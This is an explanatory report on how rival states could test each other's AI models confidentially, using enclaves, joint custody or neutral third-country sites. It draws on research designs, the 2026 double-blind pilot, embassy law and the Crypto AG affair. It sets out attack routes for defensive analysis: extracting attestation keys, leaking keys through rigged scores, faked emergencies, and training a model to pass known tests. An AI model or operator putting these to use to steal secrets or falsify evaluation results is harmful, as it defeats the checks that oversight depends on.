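# Neutral sites and joint custody for AI evaluation hardware shared by rival states

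## Why the party that holds the hardware has the advantage

Neutral sites and joint custody are two proposed arrangements for testing an AI model when the state that owns it and the state that wants to test it are rivals. A neutral site is a facility in a third country. Under joint custody, nobody may access the computers unless representatives of both states are present. Either arrangement can be used without the other, and both are meant to ensure that neither state is ever alone with the computers that run the test.

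AI evaluations give a model questions or tasks and grade what it does, often to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Two states that agreed to limit dangerous models would need a way to check each other's models, and they would face a problem that AI companies and outside testers already have. The owner state does not want to hand over its model, because the examining state could keep a copy. The examining state, which has to believe the result, does not want to hand over its questions, because the owner state could train the model to answer them well, or harmlessly. If the two states test each other's models, each has both concerns.

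### A test with two secrets

A confidential evaluation tests a model while keeping its weights secret from the examining state and the test questions secret from the owner state. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a copy of them is a copy of the model. The two states first agree on the software that will put the questions to the model and grade the answers. The owner state then supplies the weights, and the examining state supplies the questions. The output is only a score, or a pass or fail.

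An evaluation can go wrong in three ways. The examining state can steal the weights, the owner state can steal the questions, or someone can falsify the result. The owner state can falsify it by submitting a less dangerous model than the one it uses, and whoever runs the computers can do so by replacing the agreed software or changing the score before reporting it. An examining state that wants a pretext might prefer a falsely bad result.

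In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call the underlying conflict a mutual privacy problem. It exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each require some information that the other wants to keep private. "Information" here includes assurances, such as the assurance that what the evaluator received is accurate, so the definition also covers falsified results. They criticize current practice for protecting the owner's secrets while mostly neglecting the evaluator's.

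Owners still have reason to be careful. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the British defence institute RUSI, lists seven security risks of letting outsiders test a closed model, starting with model theft. The paper does not cover government evaluators, but a rival state would have at least the same opportunities as other outsiders, and more people and money to use them.

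To illustrate the size of these secrets, suppose the model is 1 terabyte and the examining state has 5,000 secret questions, averaging a thousand characters each. That is a modest number of questions. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks, uses over 24,000 in its AILuminate safety test. Trucks deliver 100 servers to the site. The owner state supplies the model as an encrypted file and releases the 256-bit decryption key only once it is satisfied with the machine that will receive it. Now suppose somebody finds a way to leak data from the building at one bit per second.

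| Item | Size | Time to leak at one bit per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | about 250,000 years |
| 5,000 questions | about 5 megabytes | about 15 months |
| One encryption key | 32 bytes | a little over 4 minutes |
| A score from 0 to 5,000 | 13 bits | 13 seconds |

A limit on how much data can leave the building therefore protects the weights well and the questions somewhat. It barely protects the key, which is all a thief needs to read an encrypted file they already have.

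### Enclaves and attestation

The usual technical answer is an enclave, which engineers call a trusted execution environment or TEE. It is a protected part of a chip meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's own operator. Chip makers developed enclaves largely for cloud computing, where a customer runs software on somebody else's machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the mechanism, which for two states would go roughly like this:

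1. At the factory, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip generates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops.
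3. As the software loads, layer by layer, each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes.
4. The chip signs a report that contains these fingerprints. This signed statement about what software is running is the attestation. It also includes a random number that the recipient has just supplied, which stops anybody from replaying an old report, and a public key that the enclave made at start-up, with which the recipient can set up an encrypted channel to that enclave.
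5. Each state compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. If they match, it sends its secret. If they don't, it sends nothing.

Step 5 is only useful if a state can work out the correct fingerprints itself, which it can do when the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, bit for bit. The lowest layers of firmware are closed-source, so everybody has to trust the chip maker for those.

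The software that runs the model may also contain trade secrets, and neither side wants to approve code it cannot read. Trask and colleagues let each party black out passages, provided the hidden code calls only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The examining side can then be fairly confident that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, even without knowing what it computes.

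### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

The nearest thing to a confidential evaluation between rivals is a commercial pilot that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it for a general audience. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model in Google's Gemini family. Google's partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the non-profit software developer OpenMined, MLCommons, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditing body.

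AVERI tested the model with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context. Each side used OpenMined's PySyft program to upload its material, review the other's code, and approve the run before it could start. Both sides had real secrets at stake in 2026, unlike in a 2024 trial of the same approach with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

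The prompts and the weights travelled over encrypted connections into one enclave, which combined an Intel processor with a single NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a summary of the pilot documents, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run, and it then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score. AVERI therefore saw the model's full answers, and an owner state would probably not let a rival take that much away.

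Google owned the model, and the test ran on Google Cloud machines in a building Google operated. Trask and colleagues disclose two other ways the pilot depended on Google. First, some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and replacing it with open-source parts was too much work for the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system bit for bit because the build requires private signing keys.

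The pilot's design is still reasonable for its purpose, which was to keep test questions from ending up in later training runs, whether deliberately or by accident. Google has little reason to take its own servers apart to read a safety benchmark, but a state that hosts its rival's test has a strong reason to do so.

The pilot was also smaller in scale than the invented case. Its H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the invented case's 1-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips. The weights would have to move between chips over cables, and every chip and cable would need protection. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of machines as their next step.

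### What a host with a laboratory can do

According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave gives strong protection as long as the computing provider and the chip maker do not collude. They add that a provider who physically inspected the memory or disk would find only encrypted data, because no software can read out the keys. That reason addresses only software, but a host (whoever runs the building, including its power, cooling and doors) can also open the case and attach instruments to the circuits.

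Enclaves are designed mainly to stop software attacks, such as a system administrator with full privileges trying to read a customer's memory, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an independent essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Commercial operators rely on locked cages and cameras to keep rogue employees away from the chips, but under a treaty, the state under inspection may own the cages and cameras. In that case, Gloria Z considers extracting keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory "relatively low-hanging fruit". Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this type on commercial enclaves.

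A commercial audit supports the same conclusion. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the enclave system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp, and by launch Meta had fully fixed 16 of the problems the firm found and partly fixed four. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists physical security among the harder challenges that remained for enclave systems in general.

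The signing key from step 1 is the most valuable thing to extract. As Gloria Z points out, whoever holds it can in principle produce a valid attestation for any software, without having the chip. Suppose the examining state hosts the invented test, opens one of the 100 servers and extracts this key. It then uses an ordinary, unprotected computer to sign a report with all the right fingerprints. The owner state checks the report, finds nothing wrong, and releases the 256-bit key. The host already has the encrypted file on its disks, so it can now decrypt the model, even if the other 99 servers are in perfect order.

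If the owner state hosts instead, the same trick gives it the 5,000 questions and lets it report any score it likes. The choice of host therefore determines which secret is at risk, but either host can falsify the result. Extra keys held by different parties would make a forged attestation harder to pass off, but attestation alone cannot show that the result is genuine, because it is evidence about software and comes from a chip that the host may have tampered with beforehand.

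### Cheating that depends on secrecy

Nobody can promise today that hardware will resist a break-in by a host state that has a well-equipped laboratory, months of access and perhaps influence over a chip maker. A more modest aim is to make a break-in likely to be detected.

This aim makes sense against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will break any rule, but only if it expects not to be caught. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the other side finds out, and p the chance of discovery. If discovery also wipes out the gain, cheating is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so it stops being worthwhile once p exceeds G/(G + L). To deter cheating, the chance of discovery must exceed 10 per cent if the loss is nine times the gain, and 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss.

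No court can compel either state to respect the other's secrets, so a state that cheats is punished only if the other finds out. The other state can then end the agreement, refuse further tests of its own models, or retaliate in some other field. Gloria Z is describing this kind of cheating when she writes that states would have "extreme incentives to covertly circumvent the agreement." She thinks the incentives grow when each state suspects the other of already cheating, which is a reason to want both to see that cheating would probably be discovered.

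The value of discovering a cheat depends on what the cheat was after. An examining state that learns of a leak can write 5,000 new questions, and the two states can throw out a falsified result and run the test again, but they can't undo the theft of model weights. The calculation also assumed that exposure cancels the gain, which is false for a copied model. The chance of discovery needed to deter theft therefore rises to G/L, and if the thief gains more from the model than it loses through exposure, even certain discovery won't deter it. The prospect of discovery still protects the weights, but less well, so an owner state will want physical barriers too.

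Sole custody pushes p towards zero. A host alone in its own building can take as long as it likes, ruin ten servers while learning how to open the eleventh, and replace the ruined ones. The rival sees only the attestation reports, which will be in order.

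## Proposed arrangements, from a room in the owner's data centre to a third country

If neither state should be alone with the hardware, the two must agree on where to keep it and who will be present. Since 2024, researchers have published at least four designs, none of which has been put into practice. They range from a data centre in a third country to a guarded room inside the owner state's facility.

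The designs also differ in purpose. Some would test finished models, while others would check what a rival's AI chips are doing from day to day. Daily checks need access to secrets far more often, which affects where the hardware should be kept.

### A data centre on neutral ground

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make a detailed case for a third country. They propose a "neutral mutually verified data center" in a country not strongly aligned with either side. A third state or an international body would control the building. The two rivals would inspect and monitor the hardware and share physical control of it, so that in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree.

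With the 1-terabyte model and 5,000 questions from the invented case, a test could go like this:

1. The owner state's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment to the model, such as a hash, which identifies the exact file without revealing it. The examining state keeps a copy.
2. The owner state sends the encrypted weights to the neutral site on disks and sends the decryption key separately. It can encrypt the key so that only one particular machine at the site can read it.
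3. That machine checks the weights against the commitment, runs the agreed software and puts the examining state's questions to the model.
4. Both states approve the release of the result. Nothing else leaves.

Step 1 helps only if the examining state trusts the machines that made the commitment. Otherwise the owner could commit to a harmless model and go on using a dangerous one. Harack and colleagues therefore pair the neutral site with a data centre on the owner's territory, whose hardware both states have also inspected. With a neutral site, the owner does not have to host the test, but it still has to admit foreign inspectors, who would be there a lot at the beginning and return later for hardware changes, random checks and challenges.

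In one variant, hardware in the owner's data centre encrypts the finished model with one key from each state. The owner can't use the model until the test is over and the examining state has handed over its key. This gives the owner a reason to clear up awkward findings quickly. It also lets the examining state delay a rival's expensive model, so the owner would presumably insist on a deadline.

When automated tests give unclear results, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors into the building. The owner approves what each assessor may see, and the assessor reports one bit per judgement, compliant or not. One suggestion is to send that bit with a flag that observers can see from far outside.

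Assessors would remember what they had seen, and staff can't wipe a person's memory as they can a computer's. Assessors might therefore have to accept a ban of several years on working for any state or major AI company. At the extreme, they might have to live for years cut off from outside contact, which the team considers unworkable in most cases.

The site could also have an air gap, meaning no connection through which it can send or receive remote signals. An air gap makes theft harder, but it also makes the building harder to monitor, because monitoring only helps if information about the building gets out. If the monitoring equipment is also cut off, each state needs some other way to check whether its rival has tampered with it. A site with a wired connection avoids this problem, but its outgoing line has to be guarded.

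Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately. States could also convert an existing building, although inspecting all of it might offset some of the savings. The main technical barriers are security problems for which nobody has published a robust solution. The team knows of no civilian AI data centre that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Joint inspection makes a data centre harder to secure because it adds people and data connections that an attacker could exploit.

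### A building that makes up for weak chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a shared data centre because they doubt that existing chips are secure enough. They think enclaves have nearly solved the problem of secure testing in theory, at least for basic tests, but that current hardware may not be good enough for use between states. NVIDIA did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks, and AI chips have had too little real-world testing to be trusted. If the flaws cannot be fixed, even simple guarantees could take several years.

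One proposed alternative is a mutually trusted data centre, where both states consider a leak very unlikely. Strong security around the building then provides some of the protection that the enclave can't.

Such a building also allows more thorough tests. An examining state may want to study the model's internal workings or fine-tune it (train it a little further), because a model that fails a dangerous task at first may manage it after some adjustment. In an enclave, the two states would have to specify in advance which code may run and what the evaluators may see. Inspectors in a trusted building could improvise, though they would also have more chances to steal something.

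Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They note that a secure building does not prove that the owner has brought the right model. If outsiders can use the deployed model through its ordinary interface, the examining state can repeat the test there and see whether the model behaves the same way, but it cannot do this for a secret military model.

### One state inside, the other at the exits

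*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers outside the owner's AI data centres. The examining state supplies, guards and operates the chips, so it has reason to trust their output. The owner state, or someone it trusts, runs an "outer room" and controls what leaves.

The staff of the outer room block wired and radio communication, which may require a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops radio waves. They watch the operators work, make sure the screens show only what they should, and check that nobody leaves with a storage device. The last check is essential in the invented case, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold the entire 1-terabyte model.

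The examining state can smuggle very little else out in a pass-or-fail result. Baker and colleagues recommend that the owner monitor both the content and the length of outgoing messages.

Even small outputs can leak a secret over many tests. A false score from 0 to 5,000 can carry 12 bits, so a rigged machine could leak a 256-bit decryption key in 22 false scores. If the examining state had copied the encrypted model on its way to the cluster, it could then decrypt its copy. To prevent this, the owner would need a new key for every delivery and machines that keep nothing between tests.

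This design protects the examining state's questions by keeping them on that state's own equipment. The owner, however, has to decrypt its weights on a rival's machines and rely on the outer room to contain them. Baker and colleagues concede that bribery or some other trick might defeat the outer room, but point out that owners already accept such risks in their own data centres. That comparison somewhat understates the risk, because a thief who bribes a guard at the owner's data centre still has to get to the model, whereas the rival's operators already have it running on their machines.

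The trusted chips could also be kept at the owner's site. Both states would then have to vet the equipment itself, and Baker and colleagues expect this to be harder for full computers than for simple sensors.

### A room in the owner's data centre

The fourth design keeps everything at home. It comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft that MIRI also published. Cankaya wants to check the everyday work of a rival's AI chips, which takes four steps:

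1. Devices on the network cables record hashes of the data that enters and leaves the owner's AI servers. The examining state receives only the hashes.
2. The examining state later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data into an auditing room in the same facility.
3. Computers in the room repeat the original computation to see whether the owner described it truthfully.
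4. Software then checks whether the computation broke any of the agreed rules.

The room can run any program the states agree on, so it could also test a new model before they approve it for use.

Confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. According to Cankaya, the room would contain at least three small clusters of computers, which might fit into three server racks. The owner trusts one cluster, the examining state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three receive the same inputs, and any disagreement among their answers blocks the output and starts an investigation. If they agree that there is no problem, the examining state gets back only the hashes it asked about. If they agree that there is one, the output can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

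Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards watch the equipment for as long as it is in use, and doubts that seals and similar devices alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. The owner can require inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and monitor each other. Cankaya leaves some basic questions open, including where the examining state's representatives would sit and how to supply the room with power safely.

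| Design | Where the hardware stands | Who guards it | Who may enter | What may leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harack and colleagues | Preferably a neutral country | A neutral institution, with both states sharing physical control | People whom both states accept | Whatever both states approve; one bit per human judgement |
| Scher and Thiergart | A data centre that both states trust | Strong security that satisfies both | Possibly inspectors with broad access to the model | Test results, but no sensitive information |
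| Baker and colleagues | A small cluster, usually outside the owner's data centres | The examining state guards the chips; the owner's side guards the exits | The examining state's operators, under supervision | A small, agreed amount, such as pass or fail |
| Cankaya | A room in the owner's data centre | Cameras, sensors or vetted guards | Inspectors, with a record of what they handle | A minimal report, once all clusters agree |

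### Whether the weights should travel

The main disagreement is whether to bring the test to the model or the model to the test.

The first argument for keeping the hardware in the owner's data centre is that it protects the model's weights, whose theft is the one loss that nobody can undo. If the encrypted weights are sent to another country, someone may copy the file on the way and then need only the key, which could leak through a channel far too slow to transmit the whole model. If the file stays in the owner's building, a thief who steals the key must still get about a terabyte of data out before the key is of any use.

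A room in the owner's data centre is also quicker to set up, because the owner already guards the building and no third country has to agree. Cankaya wants a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that the design can meet these requirements.

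A room in the owner's data centre would still need extreme care, because the examining state has programmed the machines in it and those machines handle the owner's secrets. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could therefore matter. A machine can be rigged to send particular bits, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about what a military model can do.

The objection to a room in the owner's data centre is that the owner would control the doors, power and cooling of a room that holds its rival's secret questions. Foreign guards would not remove this advantage, as Harack and colleagues explain with the example of an embassy. The host state can still limit which people and equipment reach the embassy, monitor signals that come out, and seize it by force. An examining state would fear that its questions might leak and that the result might be rigged.

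On neutral ground, the host country has these powers instead of either rival, and it should have less reason to use them for one side. Seizure would still be a danger, so Harack and colleagues suggest that each rival might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with a memory, without asking the other.

A shared site also means fewer places to guard. Suppose the owner state has 20 data centres with an auditing room in each, and every room has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking unnoticed. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one room leaks in a given year is about 18 per cent. A single shared site with the same weakness would have a 1 per cent chance, and the two states could guard one site much better than 20.

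Cankaya accepts that more rooms mean more points of failure, and asks whether a few shared rooms would be better. Secrets would then have to be moved out of the owner's data centres in a way the responsible authorities would accept, and Cankaya does not settle on a method in the draft.

This objection is much weaker for tests of finished models. Daily audits may need a room in every monitored data centre, but a state can bring all its finished models to one room on its own territory. Two states that test each other's models can then choose between two home rooms and one neutral site. A single breach could expose both states' models at the neutral site, but only one state's models at a home room.

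Harack and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the journey. States could develop and run some of their models in neutral data centres from the start, so that the testing hardware would be in the same building. Any state that left the agreement would risk losing the computers it had placed there, which would make its promise to stay more believable. But the states would also have much more to lose if the host seized the building. The team imagines the rivals moving their computing power there gradually and in step.

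For a test of a finished model, the choice depends largely on whether the examining state could detect tampering in its rival's building. If it could, a room in the owner's data centre would be attractive, because the owner can best protect the weights there and the states could repair the other kinds of damage. If tampering would go unnoticed, a test there would still keep the model safe but would prove nothing about it. The states would then be better off using a neutral site, provided they can keep decrypted weights and keys from leaking out of a building that neither owns.

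The best location could also vary from test to test. Harack and colleagues point out that one state sometimes has more to lose than the other. When the examining state checks a secret military model against fairly general rules, the owner has far more at risk, which favours a room in the owner's data centre. When the test questions are expensive and sensitive, both states have a lot to lose, and a neutral site looks better.

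### How far governments have got

All four designs assume an agreement that rival states have not yet made. Cankaya's draft supposes that the United States, China and others want one.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios and Reuters reported that month. The next exchange was due by November. Neither step requires either state to give the other access to its models.

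In 2025, Baker and colleagues observed that lawmakers in both countries appeared to be retreating from stricter AI rules because each side feared falling behind the other. They think a serious scare could change this, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons. But a scare would leave little time to build anything, and Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that states must start early.

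A government can make some preparations without a treaty or a partner. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, as do Scher and Thiergart. Foreign inspectors could then visit a data centre without getting close to anything else its owner wants to hide.

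## What a neutral host country can and cannot provide

Two rivals that put test hardware in a third country need its government to promise that police will stay out of the building and leave the staff alone, that customs officers will let sealed cargo through, and that the host won't seize the hardware in a crisis. The site also needs reliable electricity. Existing treaties contain most of these promises, but a treaty can't physically stop the host from breaking them, and a host that does so in secret is as dangerous as any other building owner.

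### What embassy law covers

The closest model is the 1961 treaty on embassies, the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law, 1961). Nearly every state has joined it and most comply with it, according to the legal scholar Eileen Denza's introduction for the United Nations (*Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*).

Under the Convention, the host's officials may enter an embassy only with the consent of the head of mission, and the text makes no exception for fires. The host may not search or requisition anything inside, and it must protect the building from intruders. The Convention also protects the embassy's archives and documents wherever they are, which would presumably cover a disk of encrypted weights on its way to the site.

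Diplomats and an embassy's technical staff are immune from arrest and prosecution. The people running the servers would probably count as technical staff, although a local court can hear civil claims against such staff over things they did off duty. Locally hired citizens of the host country get only the protection the host chooses to give them, so a local electrician with access to the server room could be arrested and questioned about the room.

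The host can expel any diplomat at any time without giving a reason, and it can limit the size of a state's mission to what it considers reasonable. An embassy can work for a while with fewer people, but joint custody would stop as soon as one state had nobody left to send.

The Convention protects cargo sent as a diplomatic bag, which the host may neither open nor detain. Countries along the route must give it the same protection. The text sets no limit on size or weight, so a crate containing a server could in principle travel as a bag if it is properly marked and the server is for official use. The Convention does not mention X-rays or other scans, so two states moving 100 servers by truck would want to agree beforehand on whether to allow them.

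An ordinary embassy would be the wrong legal form for a test site. Its premises may be used only for diplomatic purposes, such as negotiating with the host or reporting on conditions there, unless a special agreement allows more. An embassy also has one head, who can let the police in without anyone else's consent, while each rival at a shared site would want a veto over that decision.

### Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg

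Estonia and Luxembourg have a special agreement of this kind for a data centre. Estonia stores copies of important government databases in Luxembourg so that the state could keep working if it lost its computers at home. The site was already operating when Euronews (2019) quoted a Luxembourg official who called the site's immunity "the innovative part". The press calls it a data embassy, but Luxembourg's government insists that it is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it.

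The two countries signed the agreement in June 2017, and its full text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* No 7185 (2017), the bill with which Luxembourg's government asked parliament to approve it. The main terms are these:

- Luxembourg's officials may enter only with Estonia's approval. In a fire or another dangerous emergency, they may assume that they have it.
- Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and its data have the status of state archives, which nobody may search or seize.
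- Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own. The government's commentary promises physical security that meets NATO standards.
- Estonia may encrypt its communications and send couriers.
- Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative.

Two rivals could copy much of this agreement, but they would have to fill some gaps. It gives no immunity to people, so Luxembourg could arrest a visiting technician. It requires Luxembourg to provide the premises "in full working condition" and, in an emergency, to give their communications the same priority as an embassy's, but it has no equivalent clause for power. A server with eight high-end AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 100 such servers would need about a megawatt before cooling. A host agreement should specify the power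 supply and let the rivals bring their own generators, partly because whoever controls the power can use it to disturb a computation.

Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg also rests on trust that rivals would not have. The two countries are allies in NATO and the European Union, and Estonia worries much more about losing its data at home than about Luxembourg stealing it. ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg* reports that the servers' location is secret and that only people cleared by Estonia have access. At a shared site, both rivals would know where the servers were, and each would have to admit people chosen by the other.

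### A joint body or a visiting court

The rivals could create a small joint organization and have it sign a headquarters agreement with the host country, instead of each signing its own. Host countries have long experience with these agreements. The Netherlands published its agreement with Europol, the European police agency, in its treaty series, the Tractatenblad (1998). Europol's headquarters are inviolable, and the definition of its archives expressly includes computer data, whereas the Vienna Convention leaves that inclusion to interpretation. A joint testing body could have similar protection, with an internal rule that its director may admit outsiders only if both states consent.

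In 1998, the Netherlands agreed to host a Scottish court to try two Libyans accused of bombing Pan American flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. British and American prosecutors had charged the two men. *Trial of Lockerbie Suspects Before a Scottish Court in the Netherlands* (1998) explains that Libya refused to surrender them to either country, and that both countries refused to give Libya the evidence it would have needed to try them itself. The deadlock resembles the one over AI tests.

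The solution was a trial on neutral ground. Under a treaty with the United Kingdom (Tractatenblad, 1998), the Netherlands provided Camp Zeist, a former air base, as premises where a Scottish court could sit and hold the accused. The Netherlands agreed to host the court only for this trial and only for as long as it lasted. The UN Secretary-General could nominate observers for the public hearings.

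The treaty came into force in January 1999. The trial had still not begun by December, and the two governments had to exchange notes to extend the treaty (Tractatenblad, 1999). The treaty ended on 15 March 2002 (Dutch government treaty database, Overheid.nl). The day before, appeal judges had upheld the conviction of one of the two men, the other having been acquitted at trial.

Camp Zeist shows that a state can run even a criminal court on foreign soil and close it when the work is done. A testing site could also have a narrow purpose and an end date, which might make a host more willing to accept it, although the host could demand something in return for each extension. The case is less helpful on security, because Britain and the Netherlands were allies, the hearings were public, and the Dutch had no obvious reason to spy on the court.

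For an AI test, both rivals should sign the same document as the host. If only one did, the other would have no claim against the host when something went wrong. Klip (1999) points out in *Lockerbie Trial in the Netherlands* that the United States supported the plan for the trial but never joined the treaty, so the outcome would not bind it.

### The Swiss firm that belonged to the CIA

The strongest warning against relying on a neutral country is the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. American and German intelligence services secretly owned the company and used it to read its customers' messages.

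The fullest official account is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee heard from 32 current and former officials and studied the surviving files. It also had a copy of an internal American history of the operation, which it judged authentic despite some errors about Switzerland.

According to that history, American intelligence first worked with the company's Swedish owner, and in 1970 the American and German services took over the firm together. The Germans left at the end of 1993. The company exported both "strong" machines and "weak" ones, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with realistic effort.

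Swiss officials had early hints. In 1977 the firm's former head of research identified its owners to the federal police and said that it deliberately weakened machines meant for foreign customers. In 1979 the army's signals office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. The office examined it and could neither prove nor rule out tampering, but found that the circuits differed from the description in the user manual.

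The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had jailed one of the firm's salesmen for nine months on suspicion of spying. They interviewed him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two of them could describe any manipulation of the machines. The police traced the firm's ownership no further than a foundation in Liechtenstein with West German capital.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the firm. It was collecting technical details so that it could break the firm's weak encryption machines itself, and it later continued this work with the Americans' consent. The responsible ministers and the parliamentary committee that had followed the police inquiry in 1994 did not learn the truth until 2019.

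A Swiss minister could therefore have signed a host agreement in 1995 in good faith while part of his government was secretly helping the Americans. The committee concluded that the cooperation made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto AG did. It also found that Swiss law had allowed the intelligence service to use a company jointly with a foreign partner to spy on other countries, and still did in 2020. It criticized the failure to inform ministers and asked the government to decide how far such operations may go.

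Experts quoted by Swissinfo disagree about whether the affair broke the law of neutrality. The international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann considers it a clear violation, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel thinks the question arises only if the authorities knew. Their disagreement may depend on whether an intelligence service that does not inform its ministers counts as "the authorities". A host agreement could avoid the problem by expressly forbidding the host's intelligence services to help either guest, but the guests would still have no good way to check compliance.

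The Crypto AG case is a good reason to distrust local suppliers and the host's own assurances, but it doesn't prove that a host could cheat two suspicious states that guard the hardware themselves. Crypto AG's customers were in a weaker position than the users of a shared test site would be. They bought finished machines from a company they believed to be independent, and no rival inspected the machines alongside them.

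### When the host is the attacker

How much damage a bad host can do depends mostly on whether one of the rivals helps it. A host acting alone might want the owner state's 1-terabyte model for its own use, or the examining state's 5,000 questions to sell. It could hide instruments in the walls before anybody moves in. This is the easiest case to guard against because neither rival gains from it, so both have a reason to search the building and keep the host's employees away from the machines.

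If the host colludes with one rival, the other has only its own guards to rely on. Suppose the host secretly works for the examining state and the owner's weights are in the building. The host sets off a fire alarm and sends in a crew, as an emergency clause like Luxembourg's allows. The owner's guard leaves with everyone else, and the crew is alone with 100 servers for ten minutes, which is long enough to leak the decryption key even at one bit per second. The host could also expel the owner's guards and delay visas for their replacements.

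If a fire alarm or an expulsion forces one state's guard to leave, the host is hard to punish because the reason could be innocent. Buildings do catch fire, and a host that expels somebody under embassy rules doesn't have to give a reason. The agreement could require the machines to erase their keys whenever either state's guard has to leave, whatever the reason. Both states could also treat any hardware left with only one of them, or with the host, as compromised until they have examined it again. A false alarm would then end the test but expose no secrets. The drawback is that anybody who can set off a fire alarm can stop a test, including a state that expects a bad result.

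A host that wants to stay honest may still give in to pressure. One of the rivals could threaten its trade or territory and demand secret help, which would have the same effect as collusion. The rival could also demand that the host seize the hardware openly. The chance of discovery does not deter an open seizure, so the damage depends on how much information can still be recovered from the machines. If each rival keeps the right to erase them, as Harack and colleagues suggest, and uses it in time, the host gets expensive servers and some encrypted files.

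Legal remedies would come too late to protect secrets. Under the Estonian agreement, either side may have to wait up to three months before asking the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint missing arbitrators, and only then can the case begin. The Vienna Convention is more useful here because it requires the host to keep protecting the premises if a guest state breaks off relations with it, even because of a war. The guest may also entrust the premises to a third state that the host accepts. Two rivals could name that third state in advance and agree to apply the same rule if relations between themselves break down.

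A host could also threaten to close the site unless it gets something in return. Harack and colleagues propose reducing this leverage by putting several sites in different countries. They expect the host to gain little power in any case, which is plausible if the site is used only to test models, but less so if states also move much of their everyday AI computing there.

The extra sites would add little risk of leaks if they held no secrets until the states needed them, but someone would still have to guard their hardware.

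### Export controls on a shared site

Even with a willing host and a sound treaty, export controls might prevent the chips from being sent to the host country. The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations. In October 2022 it began to require licences for sending the most powerful chips to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It has changed the rules several times since, so the details depend on the date.

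The regulations have long applied to chips even after they leave the United States, so passing one to a new user inside the host country can require permission. They have also long covered technical knowledge. If a foreign citizen inspects a controlled product closely enough to learn how to design or make it, the law can treat this as an export to that person's country. This could affect Chinese staff at a shared site, who would have partial control of the chips and would want to open some of them to look for tampering.

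The site would therefore very probably need a licence of its own, or an exemption. A US government that had signed the agreement could grant either, so the obstacle is more political than legal. But the need for US permission would also give Washington leverage over the site, which Beijing would notice. Every replacement chip would need the same permission, and delays in granting it could slowly shut the site down.

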